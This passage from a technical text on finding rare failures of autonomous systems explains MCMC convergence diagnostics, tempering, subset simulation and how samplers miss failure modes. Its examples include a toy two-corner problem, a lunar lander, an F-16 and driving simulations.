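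Outside testers usually cannot compute gradients for the leading commercial models, which rules out Wu and Hilton's chain. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) concerns models whose internals are hidden, and it cites the gradient-free importance sampling of Eshra and Papakonstantinou. Dorman and colleagues' chain needs only the model's responses, provided the tester can have the model continue a partial response. Their TinyStories analysis used about a billion tokens. Google reported processing about 10¹⁵ tokens a month with its Gemini models, and at that rate a billion tokens would take a few seconds, although larger models may need longer responses and more steps.

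## Convergence: when a chain's samples can be trusted

Some of Dorman and colleagues' estimates changed sharply when they ran longer chains, so the shorter chains had not converged. A tester who says that a chain has converged can mean three different things:

- The chain has forgotten where it started, so the distribution of its current state is close to the target.
- Averages over its states are precise.
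- The chain has visited every part of the target that contains much of the probability.

One of these can be true without the others. In the two-corner problem, a random walk that takes a million unit steps in the right-hand corner gives a precise and correct average for x₁ but misses half the failures. A walk with steps of 3 usually visits both corners within a few thousand steps, but by then it may have spent 80% of its time in one.

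### Reaching every failure

A chain is *irreducible* if, from any starting state, it has some chance of eventually reaching every region with positive probability under the target. The Gaussian random walk in the two-corner problem is irreducible because a Gaussian step can have any length. The Gibbs sampler is not irreducible when the corners are diagonally opposite.

Irreducibility does not limit how long a chain takes to get from one state to another. That limit comes from the *mixing time*, the number of steps after which the distribution of the chain's state is within a chosen distance of the target, wherever the chain started. The usual distance is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

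The left-hand corner has probability 0.5 under p_F. Suppose the chain crosses between the corners with probability c at each step, in either direction. If it starts on the right, its probability of being on the left after n steps is (1 − (1 − 2c)ⁿ)/2. This comes within 0.01 of 0.5 after about 2/c steps, so the mixing time is at least that long. With a step size of 3, c is about 1/1,600 and this bound is about 3,100 steps. With a step size of 1, it is more than 19 billion.

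### What a correlated sample is worth

The *autocorrelation* a_t of a quantity is the correlation between its values t steps apart. When neighbouring states are similar, the average of N states is less precise than the average of N independent ones. Every pair of states t steps apart adds to the variance of the average in proportion to a_t. Adding up the pairs gives the *effective sample size*:

N_eff = N / (1 + 2(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …))

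The denominator is the *autocorrelation time*, the number of steps that are worth one independent sample.

Suppose successive states have correlation 0.98 and the correlation decays geometrically, so that a_t = 0.98ᵗ. The sum in brackets is 0.98/(1 − 0.98) = 49, and the autocorrelation time is 1 + 2 × 49 = 99. A chain of 100,000 steps is therefore equivalent to about 1,010 independent samples. In the two-corner problem, this would still be far more efficient than plain Monte Carlo, which needs about 275,000 runs per failure. But the autocorrelation time rises quickly as the correlation approaches one. Geyer works through a chain with correlation 0.99, whose autocorrelation time is 199, so 10,000 steps are equivalent to only about 50 independent samples.

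A chain's effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated. For the share of failures in the left-hand corner, the autocorrelation time is about 1/c. With a step size of 3, 100,000 iterations are equivalent to about 62 independent samples and estimate the share to within about 6 percentage points. With a step size of 1, ten billion iterations are equivalent to less than one independent sample for this share, although a million are equivalent to tens of thousands for the average of x₁.

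The tester must estimate the autocorrelations from the run itself. A simple alternative is to cut the run into 20 to 30 consecutive batches and measure how much their averages vary. The batches must be much longer than the autocorrelation time. When Geyer used batches of 50 steps on his example, the estimated variance was about 27% of what a better method gave, which makes the error bar about half as wide as it should be.

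The effective sample size needed depends on the question. In *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, Margossian and Gelman (2023) estimated the recovery time in an influenza outbreak at a boarding school. Five runs of 4,000 recorded states gave a median of 1.85 days. Five runs of only 40 states, worth about 20 independent samples, gave medians between 1.79 and 1.86 days, which they consider just as useful to medical staff. Twenty independent failures may be enough to learn what typically goes wrong, but not to measure how common a failure mode is. For a mode that accounts for 15% of failures, the estimated share would have a standard error of 8 percentage points.

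### Trace plots and autocorrelation plots

A *trace plot* graphs one quantity against the step number. A healthy chain produces an irregular band with no trend, and one still moving away from its start produces a slope.

Failure distributions make these plots harder to read. Robustness, the obvious quantity to plot, is zero for every collision if it is measured as the miss distance, and the shortfall is zero for every failure by definition. The traces of both are then flat whether the chain is exploring or has not moved.

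A chain that rejects nearly every proposal also looks stable. The random walk in 400 coordinates never leaves its seed, so all its averages stay constant and an error bar computed from its states has zero width. The tester can catch this by reporting the acceptance rate and the number of distinct disturbances next to every average.

An autocorrelation plot, which shows a_t against t, fails less obviously. About 99% of the variance of x₀ under the two-corner failure distribution comes from the difference between the corners, so for a unit random walk the true autocorrelation of x₀ stays near 0.99 for many millions of steps. But if the walk has visited only the right-hand corner, the estimate measures variation around that corner's average, and the plotted curve drops to about zero within a few hundred steps. The chain appears to mix well because it has not yet crossed between the corners.

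### Comparing several chains

Running several chains gives the tester something to compare. The standard summary is *R-hat*, written R̂. The tester cuts each chain in half and computes W, the average variance within the half-chains, and V, the variance of their means. For long chains,

R̂ ≈ √((W + V)/W)

If all the chains have the same distribution, V is close to zero and R̂ is close to one. If two of the four chains are in one corner and two are in the other, x₀ has W ≈ 0.07 and V ≈ 12.3, so R̂ is about 13. Cutting each chain in half also reveals drift, because the two halves of a drifting chain have different means.

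Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (*Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, 2019) showed that this version of R̂ misses some serious problems. In one simulation, they gave one of four chains a third of the variance of the others. The means agreed, so R̂ stayed well under 1.1, the traditional limit, in all 1,000 repetitions. A chain that takes steps too small to leave the failure boundary could produce this pattern. In another simulation, they shifted one chain away from the others, but this made no visible difference to R̂ because the target had such heavy tails that its variance was infinite.

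Vehtari and colleagues fix these problems with two changes. The first replaces every value by its rank among all the chains' values and converts the ranks to Gaussian scores, so extreme values no longer dominate the calculation. The second repeats this on each value's distance from the overall median, which reveals chains with different spreads. The tester reports the larger of the two R̂ values. With two chains in each corner, the rank-based R̂ of x₀ is about 1.7. That is lower than 13 because ranks don't reflect the width of the gap, but it is far above the recommended limit of 1.01.

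Vehtari et al. (2021) recommend running at least four chains and getting a combined effective sample size above 400. They compute it from the variation both within and between chains, so when chains are stuck in different modes, it is close to the number of modes found. Adding up a separate estimate for each of the same chains could give tens of thousands. Because trace plots of long chains turn into a blur, they suggest ranking the draws from all chains together and plotting a histogram of each chain's ranks, which is flat if the chains agree.

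These diagnostics don't help if every chain starts in the same place. Suppose reinforcement learning finds the failure (3, 3) and the tester starts four unit random walks from it. All four explore only the right-hand corner. R̂ is close to 1.00 for both coordinates, the effective sample sizes are large and the rank histograms are flat, but the chains never visit half of the failure distribution.

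R̂ for x₁ and for the robustness is close to one even when the chains are in different corners, because both quantities have the same distribution in each corner. To detect the problem, the tester has to compute R̂ for quantities that distinguish one kind of failure from another, such as each coordinate of x or the direction in which a vehicle left the road.

R̂ can also raise false alarms. In the influenza example, it ranged from 0.95 to 1.22 across runs with 40 recorded states, although the estimates were good enough. Margossian and Gelman conclude that checking an estimate can take more computation than making it, which matters when each step is a simulator run.

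Geyer (1992), in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, argued for a single long run instead of several runs from different starting points. In a later chapter, he calls comparing several starts "worse than useless" when the tester can't start a chain in every region where one might get stuck, because agreement between the chains then creates false confidence. He describes samplers that seemed to have converged until, after weeks of running, they reached a new region and the results changed radically.

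Which approach is better depends on how far apart the modes are. With steps of 3, a chain of 1,000 steps has about an even chance of never leaving its corner, while a chain of 100,000 steps almost certainly crosses, so a long run works. With unit steps, no practical run is long enough, but four chains started from independent searches, each equally likely to end in either corner, would cover both with probability 7/8. In either case, a high R̂ from adequately long chains is good evidence of trouble, while an R̂ near one reflects only the regions the chains have visited.

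### What theory guarantees

If a chain is irreducible and leaves p_F unchanged, its long-run averages converge to the correct values from almost every starting point. We can apply this result without knowing anything about the simulator, but it covers useless chains, such as the unit random walk in the two-corner problem, as well as useful ones. Vehtari and colleagues add that finite runs rarely have strong guarantees, and that decades of experience show their behaviour can be "almost arbitrarily bad".

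Hobert and Jones, in *Honest Exploration of Intractable Probability Distributions via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, ask how much burn-in a chain needs and how long it should run afterwards. Rigorous answers require a detailed study of the particular chain, so most users do not look for them. Such a study is harder for a safety tester than for most users, because the chain's moves depend on which disturbances cause failures, and there is usually no formula for that set.

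The theorems behind convergence diagnostics have a similar gap. Geyer points out that they show a converged chain will probably pass a diagnostic, but the tester needs to know that an unconverged chain will fail it. He considers *perfect sampling* the only perfect diagnostic. It uses a Markov chain to produce exact, independent draws from the target, but it requires theoretical knowledge of how the chain moves, so it does not work for a black box.

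### When tempering does not help

Parallel tempering lets a chain cross between modes by swapping states with chains on easier targets. *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions* (Woodard, Schmidler and Huber, 2009) proves that parallel tempering mixes rapidly under four conditions. Mixing is rapid if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a power of the problem size.

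1. Each chain mixes rapidly within every mode.
2. The chain on the easiest target moves rapidly between the modes.
3. Neighbouring targets overlap enough for swaps to succeed.
4. No mode loses too much of its probability on the easier targets.

These conditions hold for a mixture of Gaussian peaks with equal widths, but the guaranteed speed is too low to be useful. For two modes and six targets, even if every other quantity in the bound had its best possible value, the theorem would guarantee only that the distance to the target shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 42 million steps. With 42 million runs, plain Monte Carlo would find about 150 failures in the two-corner problem. *Improved Bound for Mixing Time of Parallel Tempering* (2023) is a later attempt to tighten such results.

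A companion paper by the same three researchers, *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering* (2009), shows what happens when the fourth condition fails. Their example has two Gaussian peaks in M dimensions with equal probability but different widths. They use standard tempering, which raises the whole density to a power β between 0 and 1. This flattens the peaks but also moves probability from the narrow peak to the wide one.

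With M = 35 and standard deviations of 5 and 6, the narrow peak's share falls from about a half at β = 1 to about 4% at β = 0.5. In 400 dimensions, the same formula gives a share of about 10⁻¹⁶ at β = 0.5. The chains that can move between the peaks therefore almost never find the narrow one, and the chains that would stay in it can't reach it. The number of steps needed grows exponentially with M for any choice of temperatures.

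Woodard and colleagues show that tempering can mix extremely slowly even when the swap rate is high and the chain on the easiest target moves fast. Testers often take both as signs that tempering works. If every chain starts in the wide peak, the usual diagnostics will rarely detect the slow mixing.

A similar problem can occur with the smoothed failure targets of earlier sections, although they are not powers of p_F. Suppose a software bug adds a tiny new failure region to the two-corner problem, with probability 3.64 × 10⁻⁶, so that it accounts for half of all failures. The disturbances around it are ordinary ones with a shortfall of about 3, so the shortfall does not guide the chain toward the region. At β = 0, the chain can draw directly from the disturbance model, and it lands in the region about once in 275,000 runs, as plain Monte Carlo does. At higher β, the chains spend more time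 near the corners and propose the region even less often. Tempering does not help find this failure, although the same ladder works well for the corners.

Woodard and colleagues suspect that every general sampling method fails in high dimensions when the distribution has narrow peaks in unknown places. If they are right, the solution has to come from outside the sampler, for example from knowledge of the code or a better robustness measure.

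### Checks that add new information

Since diagnostics can only use what the chains have visited, the more informative checks spend simulator runs elsewhere.

One option is to start chains from failures found by independent searches. If each search finds a particular mode with probability 0.15, four searches miss it 52% of the time, and the tester needs 19 searches for a 95% chance of finding it. The reinforcement learning search for the multirotor took about 10⁴ runs, so 19 such searches would take about 190,000 runs. Searches that always favour the same failure would do worse.

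Chains started in different modes show how common each mode is only if they also move between modes. In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, the proportions of pendulum falls in each direction looked wrong. Computing R̂ on the direction of fall would be a direct way to check whether individual chains had moved between the two directions.

Testers can also repeat the whole procedure, including the search and any tuning, with new random numbers. Ten repetitions take ten times as many runs and measure the spread of the estimates to within about 24%. This spread includes errors that the error bar from a single repetition leaves out, such as those from a search that sometimes ends in a different corner, but not errors that all the repetitions share. If the search always ends at (3, 3) and the chains never leave that corner, all ten estimates of P_F will be close to half the true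 value.

Comparing the chain's samples with those from plain Monte Carlo can expose a shared error. The failure itself may be too rare for plain Monte Carlo, but the tester can relax the failure threshold until plain runs produce enough samples to compare. In the two-corner problem, about one random disturbance in a thousand has robustness below 0.99, so a hundred thousand plain runs produce about a hundred of these, split between the two corners. The tester then runs the chain with failure defined as robustness below 0.99 and compares the two sets of samples. A unit random walk of 100,000 steps would probably still show only one corner, and the comparison would reveal the missing one.

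The relaxed threshold should be as strict as the budget allows. At a robustness of 1.53, the two regions are only about three units apart and the unit random walk crosses every few thousand steps, so a chain could pass the test there and still get stuck at the real threshold. The proportions also change with the threshold, so the tester should compare both methods at the same one. If the left-hand corner begins at −3.5 instead of −3, it contains 15% of the failures but about 21% of the disturbances with robustness below 0.99. This check would probably miss the software bug too, because 100,000 plain runs have only about a 30% chance of hitting it.

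### Burn-in and thinning

Margossian and Gelman recommend discarding roughly the first half of each chain as an initial choice. They use this period, called warm-up, to tune the sampler and to reduce the influence of the chain's starting point. The tester has to freeze the step size before recording states, because a chain whose step size is still being tuned may no longer have the right stationary distribution.

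Suppose the chain with correlation 0.98 starts three standard deviations from the mean. The expected distance shrinks by 2% per step, and after 342 steps a thousandth of it remains. If the tester keeps all 100,000 states, the start shifts the average by 3 × 50/100,000 = 0.0015 standard deviations, while the random error is about 0.03. Discarding the first half of the chain would remove this negligible bias but increase the random error by about 40%.

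If the tester instead runs 100 chains of 1,000 steps from the same starting point, the shift is 0.15 standard deviations. That is about five times the random error, and averaging over the chains does not reduce the shift. In this case, discarding the first 342 steps of every chain is worthwhile even though it uses a third of the runs. Starting points similarly affect Lipkis and Agogino's 10⁴ chains of 1,000 steps more than they would affect one chain of ten million steps. A tester who later needs more samples can avoid repeating burn-in by starting each new chain where the last one ended, as Geyer advises.

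*Thinning* means keeping only every k-th state. It makes the remaining states less correlated, but the tester has already run the simulator for the discarded ones. If we keep every 50th state of the 100,000, consecutive states in the remaining 2,000 have correlation 0.36, and together they are equivalent to about 930 independent samples, compared with 1,010 for the whole chain. Keeping every 100th state reduces this to about 770.

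Thinning therefore never saves simulator runs, but it can save work afterwards. Engineers who have time to replay only 100 failures, or rerun them in a slower, more detailed simulator, should take every 1,000th state instead of the first 100. The first 100 states of this chain give about as much information as one independent failure, while the spaced states are practically independent, at least within the modes that the chain has visited.

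## Coverage: which failure modes a sampler misses

Suppose the left-hand corner of the two-corner problem begins at x₀ = −3.5 instead of −3, so that it contains 15% of the failures. A chain that samples only the right-hand corner has found one of the two failure modes and 85% of the failure probability, but has tested almost none of the possible disturbances. "Coverage" can mean any of these three things:

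- *Coverage of the disturbance space* is the share of all possible disturbances that the tests come close to.
- *Coverage of failure modes* is the share of modes in which the sampler found at least one failure.
- *Coverage of failure probability* is the share of P_F that lies in those modes.

Covering the disturbance space is impossible in all but the smallest problems. Trying just two values for each of the lunar lander's 400 numbers would take 2⁴⁰⁰ runs, or about 10¹²⁰. Coverage of the failure modes and coverage of the failure probability can differ widely. If one mode holds 91% of P_F and nine others hold 1% each, a sampler that finds only the nine small modes covers 90% of the modes but 9% of the probability. An engineer needs the large mode to estimate the failure rate, but repairing the system also requires finding the small ones, because they cause all the remaining failures once the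 large one is fixed.

### Why the samples give no warning

The failure probability P_F is the sum of the probabilities of the separate modes, so an importance sampler that misses some modes leaves their probability out of its estimate. Every sample is still a failure, and the error bar measures only how much the weights of the sampled failures vary, so it does not account for the missed modes.

A Gaussian q gives every failure some probability, so it meets the condition for an unbiased estimate stated in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024), but this offers little protection. When q is centred on (3, 3) in the original two-corner problem, the extremely rare draw that lands in the left-hand corner has a weight of about 3,700. A tester who gets one such draw among 1,800 reports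 a failure probability of about 2. Almost all testers get no such draw and report half the true value.

Threshold methods can give a reasonable estimate of P_F even when they lose a failure mode. When a mode disappears partway through subset simulation, the earlier factors already include its probability, and the surviving samples represent it in the later ones. In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect tested a robustness of 12 − |x₀x₁|, which has four equally likely failure modes, one in each quadrant. With 500 samples per stage, a typical run of standard subset simulation missed some of the modes, but the average estimate over 10,000 runs was 1.52 × 10⁻⁶, slightly above the reference value of 1.33 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate becomes too low when the lost mode would have made up a growing share of the samples at later thresholds.

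### Losing a mode by chance

Suppose subset simulation keeps 100 of 1,000 samples at a threshold, and a mode holds 1% of the probability below that threshold. On average, one survivor lies in the mode, but if the survivors are independent, the chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Chains with short steps cannot return to a mode that the population has left, so the loss is usually permanent.

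The sampler can lose the mode in the same way at every threshold. If the mode's share stays at 1%, a single survivor starts a chain of ten states, each with a one in ten chance of passing the next threshold. Even if those states are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. Over five thresholds, the chance of losing the mode rises to about 72%. Tripling the population reduces this chance to 37%, and using about 9,000 samples per stage reduces it to 5%. Correlation increases the risk because states in the same chain tend to pass or fail together.

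Losing a mode that stays at 1% hardly changes P_F, though it deprives the engineer of one kind of test case.

### A region that looks safe until late

Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, constructed examples in which the thresholds lead the samples away from the main failure mode. In the simplest one, x₀ and x₁ are standard Gaussians, and the system fails when x₀ ≥ 4 or x₁ ≥ 5. The first condition accounts for 99% of the failure probability. The robustness is the smaller of two functions:

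- g₁ = 0.85 − 0.1x₀ up to x₀ = 3.5, and 4 − x₀ beyond it
- g₂ = 2.3 − x₁ up to x₁ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1x₁ beyond it

As x₀ rises, g₁ falls slowly and then drops steeply just before failure, while g₂ falls steeply as x₁ rises and then levels off. The point (3, 0) is one unit from failure and has a robustness of 0.55. The point (0, 2) is at least three units from failure, but its robustness is only 0.3, so subset simulation ranks (0, 2) ahead of (3, 0).

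The table shows what happens if the tester keeps a tenth of the samples at each threshold. The values come from the Gaussian formulas.

| Threshold | Probability of reaching it | Share due to x₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.685 | 0.1 | 49% |
| 0.267 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.189 | 0.001 | 7% |
| 0.111 | 0.0001 | 50% |
| 0 (failure) | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 99% |

At the second threshold, on average about one of the 100 survivors is in the region that contains nearly all the failures. If the samples are independent, about 39% of runs have no survivors there. In those runs, the later stages explore only the x₁ region, and the estimate is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, 110 times too low.

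Kanjilal and Bect ran this example 10,000 times, keeping a fifth of the samples at each threshold. With 500 samples per stage, most runs grossly underestimated P_F, and the typical error was a factor of nearly 80. With 4,000, it was still a factor of 5. The average estimate with 500 samples was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, very close to the reference value of 3.19 × 10⁻⁵, because the few runs that kept the x₀ region overestimated its share.

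Repeating the whole procedure can expose this problem, since some runs give estimates about a hundred times higher than others. But the reported error suggests that about four in five runs lost the region, so ten repetitions would all miss it about 10% of the time. In 500 runs on a different example, the estimates were so skewed that Breitung considered the usual interval, based on their mean and standard deviation, meaningless. He recommends computing the interval from their logarithms, which were close to Gaussian.

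The robustness function causes this problem. If the tester used the smaller of 4 − x₀ and 5 − x₁ instead, the same disturbances would fail, but the x₀ region would hold about 90% of the survivors at the first threshold and more at each later one. *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions* (Yang, Cao and colleagues) examines how such choices affect the method. With a real simulator, the tester rarely knows in advance which choice is misleading. In a driving test, for example, miss distance could be misleading if tailgating often brings cars close together without a collision, while a sensor dropout leaves a normal gap until just before the crash. The documentation for OpenTURNS, a statistical software library, warns in *Subset sampling method* that such counterexamples exist.

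Kanjilal and Bect's remedy divides the disturbance space into *bins*, each covering a range of directions from the origin, and gives every bin its own thresholds. Samples heading towards x₀ then no longer compete with those heading towards x₁. With 500 samples per stage and well-chosen bins, the typical error fell from a factor of nearly 80 to about 3, with only 6% more simulator runs. But when one bin contained the main failure mode and half of the smaller one, the method did no better than standard subset simulation. Choosing good bins therefore requires some idea of where the failure modes are. A tester without this knowledge could make a bin for every combination of signs, but this would take 2⁴⁰⁰ bins for the lander.

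Bins also have a drawback when standard subset simulation estimates P_F well. In the example with four equal modes, the bins kept all four modes but made the estimates more variable, because each bin had fewer samples for setting its thresholds. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) proposes another extension for problems in which the chains get trapped.

### How many independent starts

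Chains that start from independent searches do not compete for places in a shared population. However, if a region attracts 1% of the searches, instead of the 15% in the previous section's example, a 95% chance of entering it requires 299 searches rather than 19, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. At 10⁴ runs per search, that is about three million runs.

The tester does not know that the figure is 1%. If 299 starts reveal nothing new, the tester can be fairly confident that no missing region attracts 1% of starts or more, but there would still be about a three-in-four chance of missing a region that attracts 0.1%. A region that attracts few starts can also contain many failures. The software bug in the previous section caused half of the failures but would attract only about one random start in 275,000.

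The number of modes found only once gives a rough indication of what is missing. If 299 starts find six modes and three of those appear once each, the *Good–Turing* estimate is that 3/299, or about 1%, of further starts would lead to modes not yet seen. This estimate applies only to the search method used. Another method may reach different regions, so a few searches of different kinds can reveal more than many of the same kind. On Breitung's function, a search that starts at a random disturbance and follows the slope of the robustness reaches the x₀ region about 93% of the time, while subset simulation usually loses it.

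### Measuring coverage against true failures

DiFS, a sampler by Delecki and colleagues, uses a *diffusion model*, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by reversing a process that gradually adds noise. The tester can use the network to generate a disturbance with a chosen robustness.

1. Draw 10,000 disturbances from p(x), simulate them and set a threshold at the median robustness.
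2. Train the network on the disturbances together with their robustness values.
3. Ask it for 10,000 new disturbances, with requested robustness values spread evenly between the current threshold and failure.
4. Simulate these and move the threshold to the median of the robustness values they actually reached.
5. Add the new disturbances to the data, retrain on everything below the previous threshold and repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

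The F-16 threshold was the 30th percentile instead of the median. Requesting a range of robustness values helps the network learn from near-failures while failures are still scarce. On the two-corner problem, a version without requested robustness values took eight rounds to converge instead of four.

To evaluate the samples, Delecki and colleagues compared 1,000 of them with 1,000 true failures from plain Monte Carlo. They drew a ball around each true failure, just large enough to reach its fifth-nearest neighbour among the other true failures, and calculated two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of balls that contain at least one generated sample. *Density* is the average number of balls that contain a generated sample, divided by five. Density is about one for a perfect sampler and can be higher if the samples are concentrated in the most common kinds of failure.

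With equal numbers of true and generated points, even a perfect sampler would have a coverage of about 0.97 rather than one. A ball stays empty if the five points nearest its centre are all true failures, which has a probability of about (1/2)⁵, or 3%.

The five test problems have up to 1,200 dimensions:

- the two-corner problem, with 2
- an inverted pendulum under random torques, with 100
- a car crossing an intersection with errors in its readings of another car's position and speed, with 96
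- the lunar lander that misses its pad, with 400
- an F-16 whose automatic system must pull out of a dive with errors in six readings over 200 time steps, with 1,200

Each method was given the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem, and was run with five random seeds. The two competitors were Adaptive Stress Testing and the *cross-entropy method*, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution, here a mixture of two Gaussians, to the samples closest to failure. The table shows the two hardest problems.

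| Problem and method | Density | Coverage | Share of samples that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, diffusion | 0.653 | 0.876 | 67% |
| Lander, cross-entropy | – | – | 0% |
| Lander, Adaptive Stress Testing | 0.113 | 0.031 | 91% |
| F-16, diffusion | 0.886 | 0.981 | 69% |
| F-16, cross-entropy | 0.742 | 0.341 | 42% |
| F-16, Adaptive Stress Testing | 0.156 | 0.002 | 41% |

On the lander problem, Adaptive Stress Testing caused failures in nine out of ten runs, but those failures resembled only 3% of the true ones. This is expected, because the method looks for the single most likely failure. Ranking by number of failures would have put it above the diffusion model, even though the diffusion model had the best density and coverage on all five problems.

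The generated disturbances also showed what the failure modes were. The pendulum fell left or right under a steady torque in one direction, and the lander drifted off course because of constant errors in its observed position and orientation.

The F-16's coverage of 0.981 is about as high as a perfect sampler would score, but it is little evidence that the sampler can find separate modes, because Delecki and colleagues found several modes only in the pendulum and lander among the four robotics problems. Coverage also weights modes by how common they are, so it measures how much of the failure probability the sampler covers more than how many modes it finds. A mode with 1% of the failures would contain about ten of the 1,000 true failures, and missing it completely would lower the score by only about 0.01. A mode with 0.1% of the failures would be absent from the true sample 37% of the time.

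The comparison also includes no Markov chain, so it does not test Delecki and colleagues' argument that such chains struggle in high dimensions when gradients are not available. On the two-corner problem, the diffusion model's coverage was 0.839. A Gibbs sampler that redraws x₀ and x₁ produces an independent failure about every 25 runs, so it should score about 0.97 after 25,000 runs, half the diffusion model's budget. However, that problem suits the Gibbs sampler, so this estimate is not evidence of how well the sampler would do on the lander.

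Both metrics require true failures, and collecting them for the lander took two billion plain runs. A tester who could do that many runs on a new system would already have its failures. For a rarer failure, the tester has to assume that a sampler with good coverage on these benchmarks will also do well on the new system.

### Importance samplers with several centres

*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) combines thresholds with importance sampling from several Gaussians. Each Gaussian contributes its best samples to the pool that sets the next threshold, so that none dominates. The method then assigns every sample to the Gaussian most likely to have produced it and refits each Gaussian to its assigned samples. This makes the Gaussians more likely to move into different failure modes.

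One of the test problems has two variables, four failure modes, and a failure probability of P_F ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. Two of the modes come within 4 units of the origin and the other two within 4.2. A method that looks only for the most likely failures would find just the two nearest modes and miss about 40% of the failure probability. With four Gaussians, Helal and Elvira's method found all four modes, while an older method that also adapts several Gaussians found two.

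With 200 samples from each Gaussian per round, the error fell from 34% with two Gaussians to 4.5% with four and 3.5% with six. Six Gaussians with 50 samples each had an error of 13%, lower than two Gaussians with 200 each, despite using fewer samples per round. The tester therefore needs at least as many Gaussians as there are modes, and can use more to allow for unknown modes. Helal and Elvira tested the method only on mathematical functions, and their problem with up to 100 variables had a single failure mode. They compared the method with other importance samplers, but not with subset simulation in its usual Markov chain form.

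Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, change the space the sampler searches. They train a normalizing flow to map between simulation outcomes, such as the position and speed of a racing car, and a standard Gaussian. They then run importance sampling in the Gaussian space, where probability is spread more evenly, and use the flow to map the samples back to simulation outcomes.

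The flow improved coverage in all three test problems. With the cross-entropy method, coverage rose from 0.56 to 0.81 for the racing car and from 0.02 to 0.59 for an F-16 in a dive. But the F-16's estimated failure probability was still about 61% too low. The spread across the 20 repetitions was only 0.1% of the true value, so a tester without a reference value would have trusted the estimate.

This method cannot discover unknown failure modes because the tester must first supply examples of each kind of failure, from data or by hand. It counts every outcome inside an ellipsoid around the examples as a failure, which probably explains some of the errors in P_F. It also generates outcomes instead of disturbances, so the tester still has to work out which disturbances would produce them.

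### From the sampled failures to the system

A tester who has a set of sampled failures will want to conclude that this is how the system fails. That inference depends on five premises:

1. The sampler's target is the failure distribution.
2. The sampler has run long enough to represent the target.
3. It can reach every failure mode.
4. The disturbance model matches operation.
5. The definition of failure includes what the engineer cares about.

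The target distribution is the easiest to check. Some samplers target a different distribution or, like the diffusion model, have no step that corrects their samples. A tester can often add the correction by using a learned generator as the proposal in a Metropolis–Hastings chain. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer do something similar with a neural network that takes the simulation's state at each time step and outputs a distribution for the next disturbance. The chain moves to a new run with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two runs' importance weights and on how close each run comes to failure. The network then trains on the chain's states. The method found both ways for a pendulum to fall, because the network learned to push the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning. However, the correction cannot recover failures that the network almost never proposes.

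Insufficient running time is harder to rule out. R̂ can show that chains differ, but chains in different modes may never mix in a run of practical length. In that case, the tester can estimate the probability of each known mode separately, using importance sampling with a different centre for each. If the left-hand corner begins at −3.5, the estimates should be about 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ for that corner and 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ for the other, which gives the left-hand corner its correct 15% share. Taking 15 test cases from the left-hand corner's chain and 85 from the other's then gives a representative set.

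No such calculation works for modes that the sampler has not found. The best evidence about those comes from plain random tests, which hit every mode in proportion to its probability. If n random tests produce no failure outside the known modes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the missing modes have a combined probability below about 3/n. For 100,000 tests, this limit is 3 × 10⁻⁵, about eight times the entire failure probability of the two-corner problem. It takes about 820,000 tests to show that the missing modes are no more likely than the known ones, and 8.2 million to show that they are at most a tenth as likely. The tester can run fewer tests only by knowing something about the system that rules out other failures, such as a proof that part of the disturbance space is safe.

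The disturbance model usually comes from data or expert judgement, and failures tend to lie in its tails, where data are scarcest. In the original two-corner problem, making the noise 10% wider raises the failure probability by a factor of 5.6. The proportions of the modes are less sensitive. If the left-hand corner begins at −3.5, the same change raises its share of failures only from 15% to 19%. A tester who later gets a better model can reweight the old failures without rerunning the simulator, by multiplying each one's weight by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one.

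This reweighting does not help when an important kind of disturbance is practically impossible under the original model. In the left-turn simulation, time steps are independent, so the chance of exactly five hard accelerations in ten steps is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³. If one real driver in a thousand is reckless and accelerates hard half the time, the true chance is about a billion times higher. A chain that samples the original model would almost never visit these collisions, so there would be no samples of them to reweight.

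A definition of failure that is too narrow is harder to fix than one that is too broad, because the chain has no samples of the events the definition excludes. If the definition is too broad, the tester can remove the unwanted cases, such as the pedestrians who walked into a stopped car in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, and the remaining failures keep their correct proportions. A tester who is unsure should therefore start with a somewhat broader definition and sort the failures afterwards. A broader definition also helps the chain move between modes, but one that is much too broad wastes most of the samples. In the two-corner problem, only about one in 275 disturbances with robustness below 0.99 is an actual failure.
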